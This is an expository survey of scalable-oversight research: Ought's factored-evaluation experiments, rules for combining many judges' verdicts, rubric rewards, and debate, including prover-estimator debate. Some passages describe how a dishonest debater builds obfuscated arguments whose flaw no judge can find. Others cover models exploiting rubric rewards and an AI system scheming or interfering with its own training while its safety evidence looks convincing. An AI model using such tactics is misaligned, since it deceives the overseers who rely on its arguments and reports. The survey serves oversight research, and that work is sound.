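Some of the errors may not have been the judges' fault. Ought found that three of the nine false claims the judges accepted were not necessarily false, and that it was unclear whether five of the twelve true claims they rejected were actually true. One expert's confidence was the only standard of truth, and no second reader checked it. Mistakes by the expert who wrote the claim or built the tree contributed substantially to eight of the twelve rejections.

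Ought listed many other weaknesses in an appendix. The experts were its own employees, who knew what the experiment was for. The same person wrote both the claim and the argument, and was told to choose claims that a depth-2 tree would support well. The claims also stayed close to the text, so the results may be weak evidence about arguments that need longer chains of inference. The mediocre results somewhat reassured Ought, because they suggested that it had not simply chosen convenient claims. It also worried that untrained experts might be worse at defending false claims than true ones, which would make the judges look better than they were.

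The comparison between depths was also uneven. Some judges at depth 2 could read up to 400 characters of subclaims plus 200 characters of rebuttal, whereas judges at depth 1 had 200 of each. The number of judges per step varied, and under a setting that follows the lowest estimate, a step with more judges is more likely to fail. The instructions changed slightly during the experiment. Many participants judged several steps of the same tree, so what they remembered from one step could affect the next. Ought asked them to report when this happened and excluded those judgements.

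Rohin Shah wrote in the Alignment Newsletter that the low accuracy at depth 2 might be specific to film reviews, and that the method could do better where answers are clearer. That is plausible, and Ought suggested trying arguments about arithmetic. But the method is meant for open-ended questions, where answers are usually less clear than the age of some characters in a film. Success with arithmetic would show that people can follow the procedure, but not whether it helps with the questions it was designed for.

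In *Evaluating Arguments One Step at a Time*, Ought also didn't give the same trees to judges who could see every step at once. If those judges had done equally well, the problem would be the arguments or the short quotations. If they had done much better, the problem would be isolating the steps, which is the essential feature of factored evaluation. Without this comparison, the experiment can't distinguish the two.

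*Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) points out that proposals of this kind assume one person can judge each subtask correctly, but some subtasks of an open-ended problem are themselves open-ended, and experts disagree about them. The paper reasonably holds that splitting still helps if each subtask is easier to judge than the original. In Ought's trees, many steps required judges to weigh fine points of wording or subtle relations between the evidence and the rebuttal. The original claim may well have been easier to judge for someone allowed to read the whole review.

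Ought published no further experiment of this kind. Commenting on Evans's *Update on Ought's experiments on factored evaluation of arguments* (2020), Wei Dai wrote that the results did not seem very conclusive. He asked what had happened to the promised follow-ups and what this implied for the approach. Nobody replied. Ought came closest to an answer in its *AMA*, a public question-and-answer session in August 2022. It said that choosing the right task had felt about as hard as choosing the right mechanism. When an experiment failed, Ought could seldom tell whether a simpler task would have tested the mechanism better or the mechanism didn't work. It also said its findings had seemed brittle and unlikely to hold up in real use.

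By then Ought was building Elicit, where users' needs determined which questions to break down. To find out whether a medical trial was double-blind, for example, Elicit might check whether the participants knew who received a placebo, and eventually whether a particular paragraph mentions a placebo. The simplest sub-questions are much clearer here than for questions about a critic's feelings, and there is no malicious expert trying to mislead the judge.

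### Small units with the whole text in view

Later experiments with people have separated two things that Ought changed together: the size of the piece each person judges and how much of the surrounding material they can see. *LongEval* (Krishna, Bransom and colleagues, 2023) had freelancers check whether summaries of short stories and medical papers were faithful to their sources. Some rated a whole summary, while others judged whether each clause was faithful, and the researchers averaged these judgments. All of the freelancers could read the full source.

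People agreed much more when they judged clause by clause. On a 100-point scale, their scores for the same story summary had an average standard deviation of 6.8, compared with 18.5 when they rated the whole summary. For medical papers, the figures were 7.3 and 11.8. *Rethinking Scientific Summarization Evaluation* (2024) found a similar effect, with an interquartile range of 0.26 when people judged in parts and 0.40 when they scored directly. In both studies, the two methods ranked the systems in the same order. Part of the improvement occurs because an average of many yes-or-no decisions varies less than a single rating, and closer agreement doesn't show that the judgments are correct.

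Krishna and colleagues also tested whether highlighting relevant passages in the source would help. Accuracy was almost the same, at 92% with highlights and 93% without. When the researchers asked five of the freelancers whether the highlights alone would have been enough, three said no and two said only sometimes. Nearly all thought they had to read the whole source, because with an isolated passage they might not know who a pronoun referred to or might confuse two similar things. Ought's judges had worked from isolated passages chosen by people with a stake in the verdict.

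*A Chain-of-Thought Is as Strong as Its Weakest Link* (Jacovi, Bitton and colleagues, 2024) came closer to Ought's arrangement. People checked the reasoning that language models gave for their answers, and the reasoning counted as correct only if every step was. The checkers compared each factual step with one Wikipedia paragraph at a time. For logical steps, they saw the whole chain, because they had to notice whether anything was missing from the reasoning. Ought's judges had failed to do this when they saw only one step.

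Even so, the checkers often disagreed. Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 for perfect agreement and about 0 for agreement no better than chance, was 0.49 for factual steps and 0.46 for logical ones. In 18% of the answers, the five checkers reached no majority on the label for at least one step. These checkers had been through pilot rounds and had no opposing experts trying to confuse them, so Ought's hurried set-up can't be the only reason its judges disagreed.

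Showing people a solution one step at a time can help them find errors if they can still consult the rest. In *Improving Human Verification of LLM Reasoning through Interactive Explanation Interfaces*, Zhou, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) asked 125 people to find errors in solutions to school mathematics problems. People who read ordinary text detected 73.5% of errors, while those who clicked through the solution step by step detected 80.6% and were slightly faster. People who saw a diagram of how the steps depended on each other did best, at 85.6%. The step-by-step interface also let people return to earlier steps, kept the problem on the screen and marked each quantity in its own colour, so showing one step at a time may not explain all of its advantage over ordinary text.

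*Recursively Summarizing Books with Human Feedback* (Wu, Ouyang and colleagues, 2021) reports the largest trial in which people judged parts of something they had not read. The researchers split novels into short sections, had a version of GPT-3 summarise each one, and then had it summarise the summaries until one remained. Human judges compared two attempts at a single summary in this process, which they could do quickly without reading the book. Their choices became the reward signal for training the model. The researchers estimated that evaluating whole-book summaries directly would have cost more than 50 times as much per comparison.

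The final summaries were sensible and contained important events, but matched the quality of human ones for only about 5% of books. They often left out important details or failed to reflect the broader context. A judge higher in the tree can't notice that an event is missing if the summaries she is given also omit it. The researchers had tried to reduce the problem by showing the model its summaries of earlier sections. They wrote, citing Ought, that it remains an open question how far natural tasks can be split.

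These later studies don't repeat Ought's test, because nobody in them was trying to deceive the judges. In recent experiments with opposing arguments, judges usually see the whole exchange. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026), for example, judges pick an answer, read a debate and then pick again.

Ought's judges also had an advantage they would lose in practice, where experts are usually right. About half the claims in the experiment were false, so the judges had no reason to trust the expert. Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025), in *Confirmation bias*, told people that a model was usually but not always correct, and had them decide whether to believe its answers to difficult questions. Neither of the two simple forms of help they tested improved accuracy overall, though arguments for both answers did help when the model was wrong. In the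 other study, people became more confident in the model's answers after researching them online, even when the answers were false.

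## Combining many small judgements into one verdict

Any system that splits up an evaluation needs a rule for combining the judgements, because each judge assesses one piece and the expert needs a single score. Different rules can turn the same judgements into opposite verdicts. Ought's rule was that every step must pass, and at its strictest it rejected nearly all the false claims about film reviews, but also most of the true ones.

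### When every step has to pass

The weakest-link rule suits a deductive argument, in which one false step can ruin the conclusion however good the others are. Its drawback is that every extra step gives the judges another chance to make a mistake. Suppose an argument has ten sound steps, and a judge wrongly rejects a sound step 5% of the time. The chance that the whole argument passes is

0.95^10 ≈ 0.60.

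A tree of 121 sound steps would pass about once in 500 attempts. For even the ten-step argument to pass 90% of the time, judges could wrongly reject only about 1% of sound steps.

Ensembling helps a great deal if the judges make their mistakes independently. When five judges vote on a step, the majority wrongly rejects it only if at least three of them err, which happens with probability

10 × 0.05^3 × 0.95^2 + 5 × 0.05^4 × 0.95 + 0.05^5 ≈ 0.0012.

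The ten-step argument then passes about 99% of the time and the 121-step tree about 87%. Both take five times the work. But if the five judges always make the same mistakes, they are no better than one judge, and the ten-step argument still passes only 60% of the time.

Voting can also help a false argument. Suppose that nine of the ten steps are sound and one is flawed.

| How often a single judge misses the flaw | Flawed argument passes with one judge per step | Flawed argument passes with five independent judges per step |
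|---|---|---|
| 30% | 19% | 16% |
| 50% | 32% | 49% |
| 60% | 38% | 68% |

With one judge per step, many flawed arguments are rejected only by luck, because a judge wrongly rejects a sound step. Having several judges vote on each step prevents most of these wrong rejections. On the flawed step, the majority decides, so voting helps only when most judges can see the flaw. An expert who is rewarded for a high score has an incentive to put the flaw where most judges will miss it.

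A panel can use a stricter rule than a simple majority. If two objections out of five are enough to reject a step, the sound argument passes 80% of the time and the flawed one passes 27% of the time, even when each judge misses the flaw 60% of the time. Both figures are better than a single judge's. Ought's low percentiles work in a similar way. But all these gains depend on the judges' errors being independent.

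### Nine judges and about two votes

Language models are cheap enough to vote on every step, but they tend to make the same mistakes. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) asked nine models from seven families whether one sentence followed from another, contradicted it or did neither. Judging a single step of a claim tree is a similar task. Kohli counted the majority answer of 100 people as correct.

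Kohli estimated how many independent judges the panel was worth with a formula from survey statistics:

n_eff = k / (1 + (k − 1)φ).

Here k is the number of judges and φ is the average correlation between their errors, which is 0 if the errors are unrelated and 1 if they are identical. The correlation was 0.391, so the nine judges were equivalent to 9 / (1 + 8 × 0.391) ≈ 2.2 independent ones. If the errors of additional judges are just as correlated, no panel can be equivalent to more than 1/0.391 ≈ 2.6 independent judges.

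The panel was right 72% of the time, whereas independent judges with the same individual error rates would have been right about 94% of the time. Even unanimity was weak evidence. All nine models agreed on 319 of the 1,000 pairs and were wrong on 9.1% of those, compared with about 0.02% for independent judges. The best single model did as well as the panel on this dataset and better on two others. More elaborate weighting of the votes hardly helped, and asking the models to reason before answering made their errors slightly more alike.

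Human judges were more independent. Kohli estimated that ten human votes were worth between four and six independent ones, though this treats the judges as interchangeable.

Other panels of models have shown similar losses. In *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026), ten judges were equivalent to 3.5 independent ones, even when they all agreed. In *SynthAVE* (2026), which used models to check product labels for online shops, 21 judge set-ups were equivalent to about 2.6. That panel still did better than any of its members, so correlated judges can still be useful. Its designers credited a handful of models that made different errors from the rest, and found that adding a new prompt for a model already on the panel helped little. Choosing models from different companies doesn't reliably solve the problem either, since each of Kohli's three most correlated pairs combined models from different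 families.

The ten-step argument shows roughly how much correlated errors reduce the benefit of adding judges. Suppose five judges behave like a single judge on 39% of steps and independently on the rest, so their errors are about as correlated as Kohli found. A sound argument then passes about 81% of the time, compared with 60% for a single judge and 99% for five independent judges.

### Small merits and a fatal error

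Many answers to open-ended questions aren't chains of steps. They have merits and faults of different sizes, and a rubric usually adds these up. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) gives the usual formula for the reward R:

R = (w₁s₁ + w₂s₂ + … + wₘsₘ) / (the sum of all positive weights).

Each sᵢ is 1 if the verifier decides that the answer meets criterion i and 0 if not. The weight of that criterion, wᵢ, is negative when the criterion describes something the answer should avoid. A result below 0 counts as 0, and one above 1 counts as 1.

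Suppose a patient asks about chest pain. The rubric gives 10 points for telling him to call an ambulance and 2 points for each of 20 minor merits, such as a remark about diet, so the total is 50. One answer tells him to call an ambulance and has eight of the minor merits, so it scores (10 + 16)/50 = 0.52. Another tells him to wait until morning but has 18 of the minor merits, so it scores 36/50 = 0.72. If the rubric also takes off 10 points for advising him to wait, the dangerous answer drops to 0.52, the same score as the good one.

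*Rubrics as Rewards* (2025) instructs the model that writes a rubric to label a criterion "essential" if leaving it out "invalidates the response". A weighted sum can't guarantee that missing an essential criterion has that effect unless the criterion outweighs all the minor ones together. *Eat Your Precision* (2026) applies the same reasoning to penalties, making them at least as large as what an answer could gain by adding more content. In the example, a penalty of 40 points would reduce the dangerous answer's score to zero.

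Another remedy is a gate. *Reinforcement Learning with Robust Rubric Rewards* (2026) describes a system that adds up the points as usual but sets the reward to zero if the answer fails any essential criterion, or only partly meets two of them. This applies a version of the weakest-link rule to the essential criteria, so it has the same problem with mistaken judges. If there are five essential criteria and the verifier independently makes the mistake of failing each one 5% of the time, a faultless answer gets zero reward about 23% of the time.

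The gate has to apply to the whole answer. *When the Judge Should Not Decide* (2026) applied one to each reasoning step, so that a step with poor logic or false facts scored low however well it did otherwise. It then averaged the step scores and added the result to other rewards, which meant a bad step still removed only part of the answer's total. The gate had no measurable effect in training.

*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* tested the combining rule separately from the criteria. The researchers trained a small model on medical questions with the same criteria, word for word, under three combining rules. They then had a different model mark its answers against criteria written by doctors and not used in training.

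| How the reward combined the criteria | Score on the doctors' criteria |
|---|---|
| No training | 54.1 |
| Weighted sum | 26.0 |
| Groups of criteria that earned points only if all of them held | 34.9 |
| One overall score for the whole list | 36.7 |

Grouping criteria reduces the reward for isolated merits. If a model meets each of the other three criteria in a group half the time, independently, meeting the fourth earns the group's points only one time in eight. The groups' scores are still added together, so one good group can make up for another that fails. All three rules left the model worse on this measure than before training, partly because models learn to exploit rubrics in other ways. The combining rule accounted for about a third of the decline.

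Criteria with equal weights in a rubric may still count unequally. Some verifiers give the probability that an answer meets a criterion instead of a yes or no. *How Reward Gain Imbalance Shapes Ranking* (2026) points out that meeting one criterion may change this probability much more than meeting another. If meeting one criterion raises the verifier's probability from 10% to 90%, and meeting another raises it from 40% to 60%, the first counts four times as much as the second despite their equal weights.

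### Formulas against experts

It was surprising that the overall score did so well in that experiment, because research on people mostly favours formulas. In 1954 the psychologist Paul Meehl compared two ways of predicting something about a person from the same information, such as test results and interview ratings. In the mechanical method a formula combines the information, while in the holistic method, often called clinical, an expert weighs it and makes a judgement. Grove and Meehl reviewed 136 such comparisons in *Comparative efficiency of informal (subjective, impressionistic) and formal (mechanical, algorithmic) prediction procedures* (1996) and found that the formula was almost always as good or better.

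*Clinical versus mechanical prediction* (Grove, Zald and colleagues, 2000) found that formulas were on average only about 10% more accurate than experts in studies of health and behaviour. Formulas were clearly better in 33% to 47% of the studies, depending on the analysis, while experts were clearly better in 6% to 16%. In many of the others, the two did about equally well.

*Mechanical Versus Clinical Data Combination in Selection and Admissions Decisions* (Kuncel, Klieger and colleagues, 2013) covers hiring and university admissions. The table shows how strongly each method's predictions correlated with later outcomes.

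| What the method predicted | Formula | Holistic judgement |
|---|---|---|
| Job performance | 0.44 | 0.28 |
| Advancement at work | 0.42 | 0.36 |
| Results in job training | 0.31 | 0.16 |
| University grades | 0.58 | 0.48 |
| Other academic outcomes, such as finishing a degree | 0.47 | 0.46 |

The formula accounted for about 19% of the differences in job performance between people and the experts for about 8%, although the experts knew the jobs and often had more information than the formula. Holistic judgement did as well as the formula on the last row, but that figure comes from only 161 students. In one of the studies behind it, with 38 students, ratings by teaching staff beat the formula by 0.74 to 0.54. The formula's advantage also disappeared for two of the five outcomes under the strictest correction for formulas that fit their original sample too closely.

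Kuncel and colleagues concluded that people are good at collecting information but less good at combining it. An expert may give an interview great weight for one candidate and little for the next, and these changes usually make the prediction worse. A formula that copies an expert's average weights therefore tends to predict better than the expert does.

This supports having people judge the pieces and letting a fixed rule combine them. But the researchers studied outcomes that could eventually be measured, so they could check which formulas worked. Factored evaluation is meant for questions where such results come too late or never. Adding up scores also suits hiring better than medicine, since strong test scores can make up for a dull interview, but good dietary advice can't make up for a missed heart attack.

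In *A Structured Approach to Strategic Decisions* (MIT Sloan Management Review, 2019), Daniel Kahneman, Dan Lovallo and Olivier Sibony drew on research about hiring to propose a compromise for large business decisions. An online summary, *Mediating Assessments Protocol*, lists the steps. A company considering a takeover, for example, first lists the separate questions that matter and gives each to a different analyst. The decision-makers discuss the answers one at a time, using comparisons with similar cases where they can, and only then form an overall view. In an interview quoted by the NZ Herald, Kahneman said the purpose is "basically to delay intuition". The method splits up the assessment much as factored evaluation does, but people who have seen all the pieces make the final judgement holistically.

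Teachers face the same choice when they mark essays. An analytic marker adds up separate scores for things like argument, structure and grammar, while a holistic marker gives the whole essay one grade. Separate scores show students where they gained and lost marks, but may not reflect how well the parts work together. In the summary-checking studies, judges also agreed more closely when they checked small units.

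Splitting a judgement can also make it worse if the rule for recombining the parts is bad. In *Forecasting Adversarial Actions Using Judgment Decomposition-Recomposition*, Gomez, Rios and colleagues (2024) had 96 people forecast three events in April 2019, including whether Theresa May, then Britain's prime minister, would call an election within 30 days. Participants first gave a direct probability, then estimated how likely a win would have to be for May to call an election and how likely she was to win. Nearly two-thirds gave at least one direct forecast that conflicted with their answers to the smaller questions.

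The researchers used four rules to combine the two smaller estimates. If someone thinks May would need a 60% chance of winning to call an election and has a 70% chance, an all-or-nothing rule, which assumes she always acts when her chances are good enough, gives a 100% probability of an election. A softer rule divides 0.7 by 0.7 + 0.6 and gives 54%. Forecasts from the all-or-nothing rule were worse than people's direct guesses, while those from the three softer rules were better.

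The improvement may come as much from avoiding extreme probabilities as from insight. One of the softer rules can never give a probability below 27% or above 73%, which protects poor forecasters from extreme mistakes but prevents good ones from being justifiably confident. Gomez and colleagues found that recombining helped the weakest forecasters and hurt the best. About half of the recombined forecasts were still worse than saying 50% every time, and with only three events, luck could have favoured one rule over another.

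### Criteria as exam questions

A fixed weight says how much a criterion should count, but not how much the verdict on it reveals about the answer. Yazdani, Souri and colleagues (2026), in *Rubric Rewards from Item Response Theory*, borrowed a method that examiners use to estimate a student's ability from the pattern of right and wrong answers. They call their version Rubric Response Theory. It treats each answer as having one underlying quality, z, and gives the chance that it meets criterion j as

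P = Φ(aⱼ(z − bⱼ)),

where Φ is a curve that rises smoothly from 0 to 1. The difficulty bⱼ is the quality at which an answer has an even chance of meeting the criterion. The discrimination aⱼ says how sharply the criterion separates better answers from worse ones. A small network predicts both numbers from the text of the question and the criterion, and keeps adjusting them during training. The reward is the value of z that best explains the whole pattern of verdicts, given a starting assumption that most answers are near average.

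Suppose a rubric has two equally weighted criteria of average difficulty, the first with a discrimination of 2 and the second with a discrimination of 0.5. A weighted sum gives half marks to an answer that meets only one of them, whichever it is. If quality has a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, Rubric Response Theory gives about 0.36 to an answer that meets only the first criterion and about −0.36 to an answer that meets only the second.

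With one small model, Qwen3.5-4B, this reward raised the share of criteria that answers met by 1.7 percentage points compared with the usual sum. With two other models it made almost no difference (−0.2 and +0.1 points), and the researchers trained each version only once. The method's clearer benefit was that it reduced the judging needed. It can pick the criteria likely to reveal most about the current answers, and with half the judging it came within 0.1 points of the usual sum with every criterion included. In a typical batch, more than half of the criteria got the same verdict for every answer to a question, so including them in the usual sum gave no information about which answer was better.

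Rubric Response Theory does not solve the problem of the fatal error, because it would give little influence to a life-or-death criterion that good and bad answers fail about equally often. Such a criterion can reveal little about an answer's general quality. The assumption of a single quality also fits badly when a rubric involves trade-offs, such as between completeness and brevity.

It also assumes that once the quality of an answer is known, the verdicts on different criteria are independent. Yazdani and colleagues found that quality explained 73% to 85% of the dependence between pairs of criteria. Much of the remaining dependence was between similarly worded criteria. Two versions of the same criterion can therefore count as two pieces of evidence even though they are closer to one.

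### Ten papers and one framework

Judges often have to express doubt as a probability, and the obvious way to combine probabilities is to multiply them. If an argument needs ten independent claims to be true and each is 95% likely, the chance that all ten are true is 0.95^10, or about 60%. Small errors in the estimates compound quickly, so if the judges say 90% instead of 95% for each claim, the product drops to about 35%. Researchers working on the theory of debate therefore look for arguments whose conclusions are stable under such errors.

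Multiplying the claims' probabilities gives the wrong answer when the claims share an assumption. Suppose one assumption is 95% likely, and all ten claims are true if it holds and false if it doesn't. The argument then has a 95% chance of holding, but multiplying the ten probabilities gives about 60%.

When separate pieces of evidence support the same conclusion, a shared assumption has the opposite effect, and multiplication gives too much confidence in that conclusion. In *Automated alignment is harder than you think*, Aleksandr Bowkis and colleagues at the UK's AI Security Institute describe a case in which an AI system has written ten research papers, each giving some evidence that its successor is not scheming (secretly pursuing its own aims). Together the papers look convincing, but they may all rely on the same framework for understanding how AI systems behave. If that framework is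 wrong, all ten may be wrong.

The effect can be large. To use invented numbers, suppose a reader initially thinks scheming is as likely as not, and each paper is three times as likely to report a reassuring result if the successor isn't scheming. If the papers were independent, ten reassuring results would put the odds against scheming at 3^10, or 59,049, to 1. Now suppose the shared framework has a one-in-ten chance of being wrong, in which case the papers would be just as reassuring about a scheming system as about an honest one. The odds are then only about 10 to 1, leaving a 9% chance of scheming. Another ninety papers based on the same framework would barely change this.

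Bowkis and colleagues list several reasons to expect shared errors. Copies of one AI system have the same training, human reviewers share biases, and researchers in a field use similar methods. Some of these links are easy to see, as when two papers use the same technique, but others are unknown. A group of papers can also depend on each other even if no two of them do. Similarly, when two fair coins are tossed, the first result, the second result and whether they match are independent in pairs, but any two of them determine the third. Kohli's formula, which uses only correlations between pairs, would miss such a link.

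The links can also change. If a new AI system learned to interfere with its own training, every paper that assumed this was impossible would become unreliable at once. Reading only a few key papers would make the evidence easier to combine, but the reader would have to trust whoever chose them.

According to Bowkis and colleagues, existing methods for splitting up an evaluation don't offer a satisfactory way to combine the resulting judgements. Debate, for instance, breaks a claim into a deductive argument, so the pieces are simple to put back together. But an overall assessment of whether an AI system is safe has to combine many uncertain findings, and someone must work out how they depend on each other. A judge who sees only one paper can't do that, because it requires looking at the whole body of evidence.

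Some of the smaller questions also remain matters of judgement, such as how relevant an experiment on a deliberately flawed model is to whether the next system will scheme. A wrong answer can undermine any assessment that relies on the experiment.

Decomposition can still help if each piece is easier to judge than the whole, but Bowkis and colleagues say it is an open question how far this holds for alignment research. They suggest testing it on questions that are easy for specialists but hard for others, so that specialists can check the combined verdict. They also propose having an AI system condense a large body of research into a few new studies, and scoring these by how well another system can use them to predict the original conclusions. People would then have fewer pieces to check and fewer hidden links between them, though a mistake shared by all the original papers could survive.

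## Long arguments whose flaw nobody can find

An expert who supplies an argument usually also decides how to break it into steps. A dishonest expert can use this freedom to hide a mistake so well that even a rival who is certain the conclusion is false can't tell which step is wrong. This is the most serious objection to factored evaluation, because the judge depends on a rival to show her the bad step. Ought's honest experts had at least read the text that showed a false answer was wrong, but on harder questions an honest expert may be unable to find the mistake.

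### One path through a large tree

Researchers ran into this problem while testing debate, a method closely related to factored evaluation. Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed debate in 2018. Two AI systems argue for opposing answers before a judge, and training rewards the one that convinces the judge. In the recursive form, the first debater supports its answer with a few subclaims and the opponent picks one to dispute. The first debater then supports the disputed subclaim with further subclaims, and so on until they disagree about something the judge can check.

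*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a large change to a program. A reviewer claims that one function returns the wrong value for a certain input. The programmer traces the function through that input, and the reviewer disputes one step, a call to a library. The programmer cites the library's documentation, but the reviewer replies that the company runs a different version. The judge only has to look up which version the company runs.

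If every claim rests on two subclaims, twenty rounds are enough to reach any one of 2^20 = 1,048,576 steps. A judge who follows a single path could therefore trust an argument of a million steps, provided that the opponent always knows which half contains a mistake. The opponent would then lead the judge to a false step if there were one, so the path would end in a true claim exactly when the argument has no false steps.

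The 2018 proposal included a proof that a judge with limited time can settle a very large class of problems in this way, including many whose full solutions would be too long to read. But the proof assumed debaters with unlimited computing power. Nobody expected real debaters to have that, but the hope was that they would understand a problem well enough to navigate an argument they could never write out in full.

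### Physics questions and coin flips

In *Debate update*, Barnes and Christiano describe testing this hope in 2020 with people as debaters and judges. The questions were physics problems about such things as icebergs, a train on a circular track and a ball on a string. The first judges, recruited online, were often inattentive. The researchers wanted careful readers who couldn't solve the problems themselves, so they then accepted only people who answered all five questions on a critical reasoning test correctly but got at least one easy physics question wrong.

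The researchers kept changing the rules as the dishonest debaters found new tricks. When debaters gave evasive answers, the researchers made them state their claims in a fixed format. When debaters used ambiguous words and later chose whichever meaning suited them, the researchers let the opponent question the debater's teammate, who had seen only the earlier part of the debate. When debaters combined true claims in a misleading way, the researchers let the opponent dispute whether those claims supported the answer.

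Another rule dealt with overconfidence. Suppose a claim has a 98% chance of being true, and the honest debater says 98% while the dishonest one says 99.99%. If the win goes to the debater whose number was closer to the outcome, the dishonest one wins 98% of the time. The researchers therefore scored each debater on the probability it had given to the actual outcome. On a logarithmic scale, saying 99.99% instead of 98% gains ln(0.9999/0.98) ≈ 0.02 points when the claim is true and loses ln(0.02/0.0001) ≈ 5.3 points when it is false, an average loss of about 0.09 points per claim.

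None of these rules stopped obfuscated arguments, which are long arguments with a false conclusion and a flawed step that neither side can find. To build one, a debater looks for a subclaim that is probably true if the debater's answer is right and has about an even chance of being true if that answer is wrong. The subclaim must sound like something an honest debater would say and must support the answer if true. The debater asserts the subclaim, argues that the answer follows from it, and then defends both assertions in the same way.

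A small example in logic shows why this works. Suppose F is false, and nobody knows whether A is true. The debater claims "A" and "if A, then F". Exactly one of these is false, but identifying it requires knowing whether A is true. The debater can then support each claim with two more, using further statements that nobody can settle, and still only one of the four is false. After ten rounds of splitting, there are 1,024 claims. The opponent knows that F is false but has to concede that any particular claim is 99.9% likely to be true.

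### No factor below X, none above X

Barnes and Christiano also give an example from cryptography. RSA-2048 is a 617-digit number published as a factoring challenge, and nobody had factored it when they wrote. The debaters disagree about whether it has any prime factors smaller than itself. The honest debater runs a quick test that can show a number is not prime without finding a factor, and proves that the test is reliable.

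The dishonest debater picks some number X and makes two claims:

1. RSA-2048 has no prime factor below X.
2. RSA-2048 has no prime factor above X.

The honest debater knows that at least one of these is false, but can't tell which without knowing something about where the factors lie. A debater who could always tell would be able to factor the number by narrowing the range again and again. The dishonest debater makes the same complaint about the honest proof, claiming that it contains a mistake without saying where. The judge hears two long arguments, and neither debater can identify an error in the other's.

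Barnes and Christiano didn't think this example would fool a judge for long. The honest debater could explain that checking the proof is much easier than factoring the number, so an opponent's failure to find a mistake is evidence that the proof is correct. They saw no similar way for the judge to tell who was right on the physics questions. The honest arguments there were long too, and a single mistake could ruin them. In two honest arguments that they only partly wrote out, less than half the tree already contained about 30 claims. The judge often had to be at least 99% confident in a claim at the bottom of the tree to side with the honest debater on it.

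An experienced physicist may sense that a dishonest argument is needlessly messy, but a judge can't check that feeling. When a reader asked whether other experts could find the flaws, Barnes replied that nobody had tested this systematically. The researchers also gave no figures for how often such arguments worked. Their examples show that people can build these arguments, but not how often a trained AI system would build them or succeed with them.

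### Fifty checks among a thousand steps

If nobody can point to the mistake, the judge can check steps at random. In an argument with 1,000 steps and one flaw, 50 random checks find it 5% of the time. The judge would need 950 checks for a 95% chance. With ten flaws, 50 checks find at least one about 40% of the time. If a tenth of the steps are wrong, the chance of missing them all is about

0.9^50 ≈ 0.005,

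so the judge almost always catches the argument.

In *Human–LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof*, Zhang, Foster and Sedoc (2026) consider someone checking a conference schedule drawn up by a language model. If the schedule has to meet J requirements and breaks at least one, checking one requirement at random exposes the failure with probability at least 1/J, whatever the model says in its defence. That is useful with 20 requirements but hardly any protection with 1,000. Some tests do better because each one depends on the entire answer. One round of Freivalds' test of matrix multiplication misses an error with probability at most 1/2, however large the matrices are, so five rounds miss it with probability at most 1/32. Open-ended questions seldom have such a test.

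Barnes and Christiano concluded that we may be able to trust an argument only when random checking would expose its flaws. The argument must be either small enough for the judge to find a single flaw or robust enough to stay correct unless it contains many flaws. Debate might still help people verify arguments too long for them to follow unaided, but those arguments would have to be small compared with the computing used in training. With enough computing to check every step, debate is hardly needed, since both sides could write out their arguments for a model trained to imitate a human checker.

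They expected that many important decisions have no argument of either kind, because experts can be rightly confident of things they can't justify step by step to a layperson. They thought this might also limit iterated amplification. A tree that contains questions the model can't answer may look just like a good one.

Factored evaluation partly defends against such arguments because the judge writes the subquestions in Ought's basic procedure, so a dishonest expert can't simply impose a breakdown that hides the flaw. But the experts regain much of that control if the judge asks them how to divide up the question, and they have all of it in Factored Justification, where they submit whole claim trees.

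### The prover and the estimator

Brown-Cohen and colleagues tried to solve the problem by giving the opponent an easier job. In their prover-estimator debate, the opponent doesn't have to find the false step. It only has to give reasonable probabilities. The debate proceeds as follows:

1. The prover answers a yes-or-no question, and the estimator gives the probability that the answer is yes.
2. The prover splits its claim into a few subclaims.
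3. The estimator gives a probability for each subclaim and for each combination of them.
4. The prover picks one subclaim and says whether the estimator's probability for it is too high, too low or about right.
5. The prover splits that subclaim further, and the estimator gives probabilities for the new parts. If these imply a different probability for the subclaim than the estimator gave before, the prover gains points for having named the right direction and loses points for having named the wrong one.
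6. They repeat the last two steps until they reach a claim that a person can judge. The prover's last gain or loss depends on how far the estimator's probability was from the person's verdict.

The estimator loses whatever the prover gains. The prover may also get a small reward at the start, and its chance of getting one is higher the more its answer agrees with the estimator's first probability.

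Suppose the prover supports a false claim with ten subclaims, exactly one of which is false, and neither side knows which. The estimator can give each subclaim a 90% chance of being true while also stating that one of them must be false. The prover now has to name an error in one of these numbers. If it says that 90% is too low and the subclaim turns out to be true, it gains 0.1. If the subclaim turns out to be false, it loses 0.9. Its average gain is

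0.9 × 0.1 − 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.

Saying that 90% is too high also gains nothing on average. In ordinary debate, the opponent would have had to guess which subclaim was false and would have failed nine times out of ten. In this version, the prover needs to know something the estimator doesn't.

The researchers prove two properties. Completeness means an honest prover can secure a reward against any estimator, if it can answer all its own subclaims and its argument is stable (a condition explained below). Soundness means an honest estimator can keep a dishonest prover's average reward low, using computing power comparable to the prover's. Soundness holds even if the argument is unstable and neither side can find the flaw. Both properties concern average rewards, so they don't guarantee that the judge learns who is right in every debate.

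"Comparable" can still mean much more work. The limit on the estimator's work includes a factor of 2^(3q), where q is the number of subclaims per round. This factor is 64 for two subclaims and more than a billion for ten, so the theorem is useful only when the prover splits each claim into very few parts. The proof also constructs the estimator with a calculation that needs the true answers, so it shows that a good estimator exists, but not that training would find it.

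### Arguments that survive a few errors

An argument is stable if small errors in its subclaims can't do much damage to its conclusion. If each subclaim has a chance of at most ε of being wrong, the conclusion must have a chance of at most

ρ × ε

of being wrong, where the number ρ measures how sensitive the argument is. This has to hold even if the errors occur in the most damaging combination.

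Brown-Cohen and colleagues use the example of a claim that most studies find a drug effective. Suppose 400 out of 600 studies do. At least 100 of those 400 would have to be wrong before the drug lost its majority, so ρ is 4. If each study has a 2% chance of being wrong, the claim has at most an 8% chance of being wrong. An argument that needs all of its ten steps has a ρ of 10, and one that needs all of its thousand steps has a ρ of 1,000. In the longer argument, even if each step has only a 0.1% chance of being wrong, the conclusion's chance of being wrong could be as high as 100%.

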